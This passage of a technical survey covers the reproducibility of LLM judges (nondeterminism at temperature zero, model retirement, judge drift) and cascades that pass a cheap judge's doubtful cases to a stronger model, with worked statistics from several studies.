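Other TruthfulQA scores come from prompted judges. *TruthFlow* (2025), for example, used GPT-4. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) compared the majority verdict of several prompted judges with that of human annotators. These are the shares of TruthfulQA answers that each group accepted:

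| Model | People | Prompted judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 42% | −4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 48% | −7 |

Adding a fixed number of points to the judges' scores wouldn't reproduce the human scores. The judges also doubled Mistral's lead over Llama, from 5 points to 10. A 20-point difference between an old TruthfulQA score and a new one is probably real, but a difference of a few points means little unless the same judge produced both scores.

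### Who holds the weights

MiniCheck is a fine-tuned grader like GPT-judge, but anyone who downloaded it in 2024 can still run exactly the same model. OpenAI had scheduled the last versions of GPT-4, the large model that MiniCheck nearly matched, to close by October 23, 2026, so researchers can no longer repeat GPT-4's half of that comparison through OpenAI. The same date applied to o1, which overtook MiniCheck when Seo and colleagues corrected the benchmark labels.

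A prompted judge can be as permanent as MiniCheck if its weights are public. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember earlier events, uses the open model Qwen3-32B to compare the agents' answers with reference answers. Anyone who saves a copy of the weights and the prompt can keep using this judge for as long as they have suitable hardware, even if the public download disappears.

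A judge with 770 million parameters is easier to store and run than one with 32 billion, but neither a judge's size nor its training determines whether it will still exist next year.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Keeping the same weights doesn't guarantee the same output. A language model gives each possible next token a score, $z_i$, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

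$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose only two labels are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. At zero, the software picks the token with the highest score. This makes the output deterministic in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

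In practice, the scores themselves can vary slightly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A graphics card performs a huge number of these additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests it is handling at the same time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the judge writes afterwards may change too.

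*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these effects on several types of graphics card and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. A grader like MiniCheck, which returns one probability, should therefore change its verdict only on claims that score very close to its threshold. A judge that writes out its reasoning chooses hundreds of tokens, so two runs can diverge at many more points.

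Some users can't even set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't offer the setting.

### How much verdicts vary

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on identical inputs. In two of the tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared a model's answer with a fixed reference answer and chose the better one or called a tie. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison:

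| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Verdicts may change more often than the table shows, because the cloud service could have returned some stored responses instead of running the model again.

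Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, also found variation at temperature zero. On average, 2.8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. These figures aren't directly comparable with Ayyagari's, since a judge that departs from its majority verdict 10% of the time gives different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

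In both studies, judges chose which answer was better overall. Judges might vary less on factual claims, many of which are clear-cut, but neither study tested this.

Variation in single verdicts mostly averages out. Let $r$ be the average chance that two runs disagree on a claim, and $N$ the number of claims. If the variation on each claim is independent, the share of claims that the judge flags will typically differ from its long-run average by

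$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{2N}}$$

If two runs of a judge disagree on 5% of claims, the standard deviation of its score across runs is 0.7 percentage points with 500 claims and 2.2 points with 50. As a judge, Gemini gave the same top five models in all ten of Ayyagari's runs, although two closely matched models lower down swapped places in four of them. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable: its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. The choice of test questions still caused more uncertainty than the judge's variation about which of two neighboring models was better.

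Someone who needs a reliable verdict on one claim can run the judge several times and take the majority. At the default temperature of 1, Yagubyan's judges needed 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. But repetition removes only random variation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with people's at only 0.275 and were on average 23 points too high out of 100.

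### When the name stays and the model changes

A model's name often refers to whichever version the company currently offers. OpenAI's "gpt-4-turbo-preview", for example, pointed to a version from January 2024. Microsoft offered an automatic update setting for the OpenAI models it hosted. Starting November 13, 2024, customers with this setting who were using an early version of GPT-3.5 would move to a later one without changing their own software.

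In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that ChatGPT's behavior on text-generation tasks had shifted substantially over a few months. Ayyagari looked for a similar shift in judging by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. When both scored the same answers to MT-Bench questions on a ten-point scale, Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 8.33 and Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. On Arena-Hard, they disagreed about which model ranked higher in about 5 of 45 pairs.

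These versions have different names, so this wasn't a silent change. But if a company had made the same update without changing the name, a developer might have thought that every tested model had suddenly become worse. There is much less direct evidence of silent changes in judges. The cloud service reported the same version of each judge throughout Ayyagari's tests, so the variation between runs doesn't show that anyone had updated the models.

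A user can watch for changes by regrading a fixed set of claims every month and comparing the number of changed verdicts with the number that differ between two runs on the same day. If same-day runs normally disagree on about 15 of 300 claims (5%), then 15 changed verdicts a month later would be normal, but random variation would be a very unlikely explanation for 40.

### How long hosted judges last

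Using a dated version avoids silent updates, but only until the company retires it. The table shows several closures from OpenAI's schedules, with ages calculated from the dates of the versions:

| Version | Shutdown date | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| o1, December 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 22 months |
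| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano, March 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |

Models seem to be lasting less time, but the table exaggerates this trend. It includes a model from 2026 only if OpenAI has already decided to shut it down, so it leaves out models from that year that will last longer.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but its schedule lists a notice date only three months before the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Three months is enough time to switch judges, but not to finish a study that tracks models over several years. Ayyagari lost a judge during the study when the cloud service withdrew an older Gemini version.

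A grader fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 mini will stop working when OpenAI shuts down the base model on January 14, 2027, even if its owner trained it recently. From January 6, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs with OpenAI, so they will have to train any replacement elsewhere.

### When a frozen judge falls behind

An unchanged judge gives consistent verdicts, but its accuracy can fall on newer models' answers as they become less like its training data.

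The informativeness judges for TruthfulQA may be an example. They learned to recognize older models' evasive replies, such as "I have no comment." When Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested several such judges on chatbots' answers, the judges agreed very poorly with people, and many flagged no answers as uninformative. The best judge did much better on answers from a model without chatbot training, with a kappa of 0.78. Unfamiliar wording may be part of the problem, but the chatbots also gave few uninformative answers. People flagged only 15 of the 300 answers in English, so a judge that flagged none would have been 95% accurate but had a kappa of zero.

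Facts can change too. One TruthfulQA question asks what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States, and the correct answer depends on current law. If the law changed, a frozen judge that works from memory would keep applying the old answer. This is less of a problem for a judge of grounded factuality, because its user can supply a new document.

The way people apply the labels may also need to change. Lin and colleagues wrote their instructions for short answers from early models. For long chatbot answers, Calvo Figueras and colleagues had to add a rule that annotators check any claims or statistics missing from the reference answers. A grader trained on the original labels has no examples of that rule. Freezing a judge makes its scores repeatable, but only new human labels can show whether those scores are still accurate.

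### What a study should record

A model's name isn't enough for someone else to repeat its verdicts. A study should save:

- **The model:** its exact version, the company that hosted it and the dates of the runs. For an open model, this includes a copy of the weights.
- **The input:** the full prompt, the answers that the judge graded, and any documents or search results it received.
- **The settings:** the temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and threshold. For a local model, the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests also matter.
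- **The output:** every verdict and probability, as well as the program that extracts verdicts from the text.
- **The checks:** the judge's error rates on human-labeled examples, and how often its verdicts change between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

The program that extracts a judge's verdicts can affect its score. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, about 24% of Gemini's responses had no readable verdict because the model kept writing until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. A study that dropped such responses could get a different score from one that counted them as failures.

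Researchers should keep these records in their own files. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which stored evaluations, and its saved prompts feature to shut down on November 30, 2026.

### Linking an old judge's scores to a new one's

When a judge has to be replaced, the simplest solution is to regrade all the old answers with the new judge. At Jev's price in the tests by Li and colleagues, regrading 100,000 claims would cost about $4.40. Regrading puts old and new models on the same scale even if the old judge is gone, but it works only if someone saved the answers, so it can't be done for a paper that published only its GPT-judge score.

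If the old answers are missing, a fixed set of human-labeled claims can link the two judges, as long as the old judge graded it before closing. Suppose the set gives these error rates:

| | Misses | False alarms | Share of claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, last year's model | 20% | 10% | 24% |
| New judge, this year's model | 10% | 5% | 18% |

The share of flagged claims fell by six points, from 24% to 18%, but part of that drop came from the change of judge. Correcting for each judge's error rates gives an estimated share of false claims of (0.24 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 20%, for last year's model and (0.18 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 15.3%, for this year's, an improvement of 4.7 points. The new judge would have flagged about 22% of last year's claims, since it would catch 90% of the false ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

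As with any such correction, the labeled set should include answers from models similar to the ones being compared.

The human-labeled set also needs to be large enough. *AMA-Bench* has 300 human-labeled answers, on which Qwen3-32B was right 92.7% of the time and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of verdicts, so the two judges disagreed on about 22 answers. The scores they assign would be the same if those disagreements had split evenly, but would differ by more than seven points if GPT-5.4 had accepted all 22 answers and Qwen had rejected them. A study should therefore report how many disagreements went each way as well as the agreement rate.

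For long-running comparisons, researchers can replace part of the labeled set each year and keep the rest. The old claims show whether the judge has changed, and the new ones show whether it still works on current answers. If the judge becomes unavailable, researchers can have its replacement grade both groups and compare the results with the human labels and the old judge's saved verdicts.

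## Can a cheap judge settle most cases and pass the rest to a stronger one?

In a cascade, a cheap judge passes its doubtful cases to a stronger one. In tests from 2026, cascades usually matched the stronger judge at between a fifth and three-quarters of its price. They rarely beat it by more than a point or two, because the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. In most of these tests the judges picked the better of two answers, so there is less evidence about how well cascades check facts.

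### When a cascade beats its stronger judge

With two judges, a cascade works like this:

1. The cheap judge gives a verdict on a claim and a probability that the verdict is right.
2. If the probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the verdict is final.
3. Otherwise, the stronger judge checks the claim from scratch, without seeing the first verdict, and its own verdict is final.

Suppose the alternative is to use the stronger judge for everything. The cascade makes no difference to the claims it passes on, since the stronger judge decides those either way. It also makes no difference to a claim it keeps if both judges would be right or both would be wrong. Let $a$ be the number of kept claims on which only the cheap judge is right, $b$ the number on which only the stronger judge would have been right, and $N$ the total number of claims. Then

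$$\text{cascade's accuracy} - \text{stronger judge's accuracy} = \frac{a-b}{N}$$

so the cascade wins only if $a$ is greater than $b$. If a cheap judge keeps 700 of 1,000 claims, and it alone is right on 20 of them while the stronger judge alone is right on 12, the cascade gains 0.8 points. The cheap judge can be much less accurate overall, as long as its extra mistakes are among the 300 claims it passes on. When both judges make the same mistakes, $a$ and $b$ are both small, and the cascade can do little more than tie.

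A cascade must also be more accurate than the cheap judge alone to justify paying for the second judge. This means the stronger judge has to be right more often on the claims passed to it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on the scoring of students' work. A small GPT model agreed well with human scores on the cases it kept (a kappa of 0.87) but much less on those it passed on (0.50). The larger model reached 0.67 on the cases passed to it.

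The cascade's total cost is the cost of running the cheap judge on every claim plus the cost of running the stronger judge on the claims passed on. If the cheap judge costs 1% as much per claim as the stronger one and passes on 30% of claims, the cascade costs about 31% as much as using the stronger judge alone.

### Verdicts to read off and verdicts to work out

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such a cascade, with the decision model Jev as the cheap judge and GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one. Jev's fee was 0.36% of GPT-6 Astra's. They first compared the two judges separately on four tasks:

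| Task | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench, 1,500 pairs) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Checking an answer against evidence (HaluEval, 3,000 answers) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Matching a final answer to a reference (150 replies) | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Choosing the correct answer to a hard problem (JudgeBench, 350 pairs) | 78.6% | 93.1% |

Jev was nearly as accurate as the other judge when the correct verdict was apparent from the text, but less accurate when reaching it took reasoning. Both judges were right on at least 99% of RewardBench's programming pairs, whose bugs are visible in the code. Jev scored 21 points lower on JudgeBench's programming problems, where a judge must trace what the code does. The gap was largest on logic puzzles, where Jev scored 68.4% and the other judge scored 95.9%.

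Of these tasks, only HaluEval tests grounded factuality. Jev caught slightly more of the false answers than GPT-6 Astra (80.1% against 79.6%) but accepted fewer of the correct ones (94.4% against 97.1%).

Some of the labels were wrong, so a member of the team reviewed 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. These were 20 controls and all 163 items, from a subset of 990, that at least one of the two judges had got wrong according to the labels. Claude Fable 5.1 made a second pass, and one of the researchers settled the 39 cases where it differed from the reviewer. These are the final decisions on items where exactly one judge had matched the label:

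| Dataset | Disputed items | Reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra | Reviewers sided with Jev | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 |
| RewardBench | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 |
| HaluEval | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The gap on JudgeBench therefore comes from Jev's mistakes, not from bad labels. On HaluEval, both judges disagreed with the labels on another 26 items, and the reviewers agreed with the judges on 24 of them. With the corrected labels, Jev scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 98.3% on the 240 HaluEval answers in the subset.

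### Is Jev less confident when it is wrong?

A cascade needs a cheap judge whose mistakes come with low confidence. Li and colleagues defined Jev's confidence as the highest probability it gave to any label, and compared the judges above and below 0.9 on the three public benchmarks:

| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev's accuracy | GPT-6 Astra's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.9 | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
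| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would score 90.2% on these items, just above GPT-6 Astra's 90.0%. The table shows that GPT-6 Astra is right only 75.0% of the time on the cases Jev finds hard, so it would be a mistake to use its 90.0% average for those cases when planning a cascade. Doing so would give a predicted score of 93.6%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that the same mistake inflated predicted accuracy by about one point in a cascade that answered math questions.

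The order of the answers also affects Jev's verdicts mostly when its confidence is low. Swapping the two answers changed Jev's verdict on 3.7% of RewardBench pairs and 11.1% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 1.5% and 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But Jev's confidence had been below 0.9 on 92 of the 95 pairs where its verdict changed, so a cascade would have passed those pairs on. Qwen3.5 27B, by contrast, had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 70% of the verdicts it reversed.

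Misleading style is harder for a cascade to guard against. In RM-Bench, each answer comes in a concise version and two more detailed ones. Jev chose the right answer 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, a cascade would have kept its choice instead of passing the pair to a stronger judge. Jev's error rate on those pairs was 3.0% when the styles matched and 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

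### Tests with the threshold fixed in advance

Li and colleagues used 96 labeled pairs of answers to find the lowest threshold that kept the cascade's accuracy within two points of GPT-6 Astra's. They then applied that threshold, 0.9, to 1,610 other pairs. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities.

| Test set | Pairs passed on | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra | Share of GPT-6 Astra's fee |
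|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| All 1,610 pairs | 31% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |

The overall gain of 0.9 points, or about 15 pairs, was statistically significant, but wrong labels may account for part of it. Jev was right in 12 of the 29 disputes according to the original RewardBench labels, but the blind reviewers agreed with it in only 5. The saving is more certain than the gain, though it is smaller than the 31% figure suggests, probably because GPT-6 Astra uses more tokens on difficult pairs.

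The same method of choosing a threshold failed with another stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the resulting threshold of 0.7, the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs. In simulations with GPT-6 Astra, the method lowered accuracy by more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels the researchers used.

They recommend a stricter rule. For each labeled item, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold is acceptable if

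$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \geq -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of items. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. Suppose the cascade loses two of 100 items and gains none. The average loss is exactly two points, which the simpler rule would accept, but the pessimistic estimate is a loss of 4.3 points, so the stricter rule rejects the threshold. With about 100 labels, it reduced the chance of losing more than two points to about 5%.

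Li and colleagues tested the stricter rule live on 570 new pairs, mostly about math, science and programming. Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 90.2%. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 for the two sets of pairs. Because Jev was weak on these pairs, the cascade passed 74% of them to Astra. The cascade was also right 90.2% of the time, at 76% of the fee for using Astra alone.

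A cascade saves time only on the cases its first judge settles. In another live run, on 510 of the earlier pairs, the median time was 0.18 seconds when Jev decided and 2.50 seconds when it passed a pair on, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 Astra alone.

All of these tests with preset thresholds asked judges to choose between two answers, not to check a claim. For HaluEval, Li and colleagues calculated afterwards that a threshold of 0.9 would have sent 17% of the answers to the stronger judge. Together, the two judges would have scored 0.2 points below GPT-6 Astra and cost 20% as much. But nearly all of HaluEval's answers are under 20 words, and checking one against a short piece of evidence is relatively easy.

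### Cascades that check claims

In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) used the same two judges to check 495 claims, 45 from each of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets, against documents. They split the claims repeatedly so that they could choose the threshold for scoring each claim using only other claims.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Fee per 1,000 claims |
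|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra at a third of the price, but so did a control that sent the same share of claims to the stronger judge at random. The two judges were about equally accurate, so almost any mixture of their verdicts would score about the same. Jev alone would have saved far more money. With so few claims, even a difference of four points in balanced accuracy could be chance.

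The better argument for the stronger judge is that it accepts fewer unsupported claims. The cascade lost about half of that advantage because Jev still decided more than two-thirds of the claims. Someone who mainly wants to avoid misses could send the stronger judge only claims that Jev accepts, since a flagged claim can't be a miss.

The two judges also made many of the same mistakes. Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims and GPT-6 Astra on 107. Both were wrong on 66 claims, compared with about 22 (100 × 107 / 495) if their errors were independent. Some of the 66 may be labeling errors or ambiguous claims, which are common in these datasets.

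Cascades look least promising when the judge has no source to check against. Li and colleagues had Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judge 200 general chatbot responses that people had labeled for false statements. The judges agreed with 54% to 56% of the labels, close to guessing, yet their average confidence was above 0.9. Jev was no less confident when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have picked out its mistakes.

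### When both judges make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) were more pessimistic about cascades in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider with three of the cheaper general-purpose models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges made 5,003 judgments on nine sets of texts, deciding, for example, whether a chemistry answer included a required point or how well a learner's essay used grammar.

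To test whether the general-purpose models would correct Jev, the researchers took its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with rating scales, 84 in all. The other three judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%). Judges with similar habits would sometimes agree by chance, so the researchers also measured how often each one gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and correct label. If the judges' errors were independent, those rates would have produced 50% agreement. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 87% and 48%.

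These are the cases that a cascade keeps. Mistakes that both judges make don't make the cascade worse than the stronger judge, but they leave few cases where only the cheap judge is right. The best Jev cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen on the test items. In the main experiment, with thresholds chosen on separate texts, the best gain was 1.5 points, and the cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. On seven sets, though, a cascade matched the best general-purpose judge at less than half its cost.

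Part of the contrast with Li and colleagues comes from the tasks. A math problem has a definite answer, which a stronger model can find by working through the steps. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench. But an essay rating depends on conventions that the judges may not know. Human raters put 36% of their essay ratings in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for Jev or any of the three general-purpose models. Passing an essay to another judge that also rarely uses those levels doesn't help. Many of Jev's confident errors may also have been matters of opinion, since the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that had several ratings.

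The stronger judges differed too. Rao and Callison-Burch reran the experiment with a more expensive model from each company, but those models still made 95% of Jev's confident errors. No cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 points. The choice of task therefore probably matters more than the price of the second judge, although they didn't test a top model such as GPT-6 Astra.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used a stricter baseline than Li and colleagues, who compared each cascade with its stronger judge. They compared it with the best single judge, which could be the decision model itself. On the essays, a cascade that started with the Decider beat its second judge by 17.4 points, but the Decider alone did better still when asked for a score instead of a label.

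Despite these differences, the results are quite similar. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 items where Jev reported a confidence of 1. Both were right on almost 98% of those items, so their shared mistakes did little harm. Shared mistakes are much more common in the tasks Rao and Callison-Burch studied. In both studies, cascades were better at saving money than at improving accuracy. Liu and colleagues got somewhat larger gains from cascades made only of decision models, but they compared those cascades with the best single decision model.

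### Thresholds with a guarantee

A cascade can also leave the hardest cases undecided. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used this to guarantee a minimum level of agreement with people. Someone who wants at least 90% agreement would choose the threshold for a judge as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred cases with human labels and run the judge on them.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
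3. Calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution, so that the true rate has at most a 10% chance of being higher.
4. If the limit is no more than 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

For example, suppose the judge disagrees with people on 16 of the 200 cases above a threshold. The measured disagreement rate is 8%, but its upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold fails. With 12 disagreements, the upper limit would be about 9% and the threshold would pass. The same method applies to each judge in a cascade. If even the last judge isn't confident enough, the case gets no verdict.

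Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of chatbot answers, with 500 labeled pairs and a target of 85% agreement. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the measured disagreement rate, without an upper limit on that rate, met the target only 54% of the time. The cascade decided 63% of the pairs and needed GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of those.

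The judges' ordinary probabilities were badly overconfident, so the researchers ran each judge five times, with sample verdicts from different simulated annotators, and averaged the probabilities. This made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as running GPT-4 once on every pair. With one run per judge, the cascade cost 34% less than GPT-4 and still decided 61% of the pairs.

The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases resemble the new ones. It held when Jung and colleagues took the labeled and test answers from different chatbots, but they didn't try new topics or languages. Overall agreement is also a weak target for fact-checking, since a judge that accepts everything does well when few claims are false. It would be better to limit the share of accepted claims that are false. People also disagreed more about the pairs that the cascade left undecided, so a model's error rate on the decided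 cases could differ from its overall rate.

### Starting with a fine-tuned grader

Small fine-tuned graders also return probabilities, so they could be the first judge in a cascade. There is little evidence on how well this works for factuality. Do Rosario and Atef ran the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck on their claims, but left it out because it scored unexpectedly badly and they couldn't rule out a fault in their own setup. Li and colleagues tried Skywork V2, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to score the quality of answers. With GPT-6 Astra as the second judge, it gained 2.8 points on RewardBench but lost 6.7 on JudgeBench, because it was too often confident about wrong answers to hard problems.

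Another option is to pass on every claim that the grader flags, whatever its confidence. *MAM-AI* (2026) did this for a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Lynx-70B, a fine-tuned hallucination detector that is much larger than most graders, checked 2,989 answers. GPT-5 then reviewed every flagged answer and sorted the problems into types, such as contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions and refusals. Only the first two counted as hallucinations. Between 36% and 57% of Lynx's flags were genuine, depending on the version of the system, so GPT-5 removed many false alarms. But it reviewed only flagged answers, so it couldn't catch hallucinations that Lynx had missed.

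Small classifiers can also decide which answers need an expensive check. HaluGate, part of *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), skips creative writing and similar requests, which make up 40% to 60% of the total. *HalluScan* (2026) predicts how likely an answer is to contain a hallucination and sends 40% of queries to a small entailment model instead of methods that need several responses from the tested model. This made checking about 1.7 times cheaper, but AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.63. Neither system passes a small grader's doubtful verdicts to a frontier model.

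The peer-review results described earlier suggest that a fine-tuned grader and a frontier model could work well together. If Claude Opus 4.7 had read only the 23% of reviews that the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged, and had given the same verdicts, it would have found the same 17 of the 20 errors with at most 3 false alarms. This approach works only if the fine-tuned model misses almost nothing, and 20 errors are too few to establish that. A model that misses one error in ten would still find all 20 about 12% of the time.
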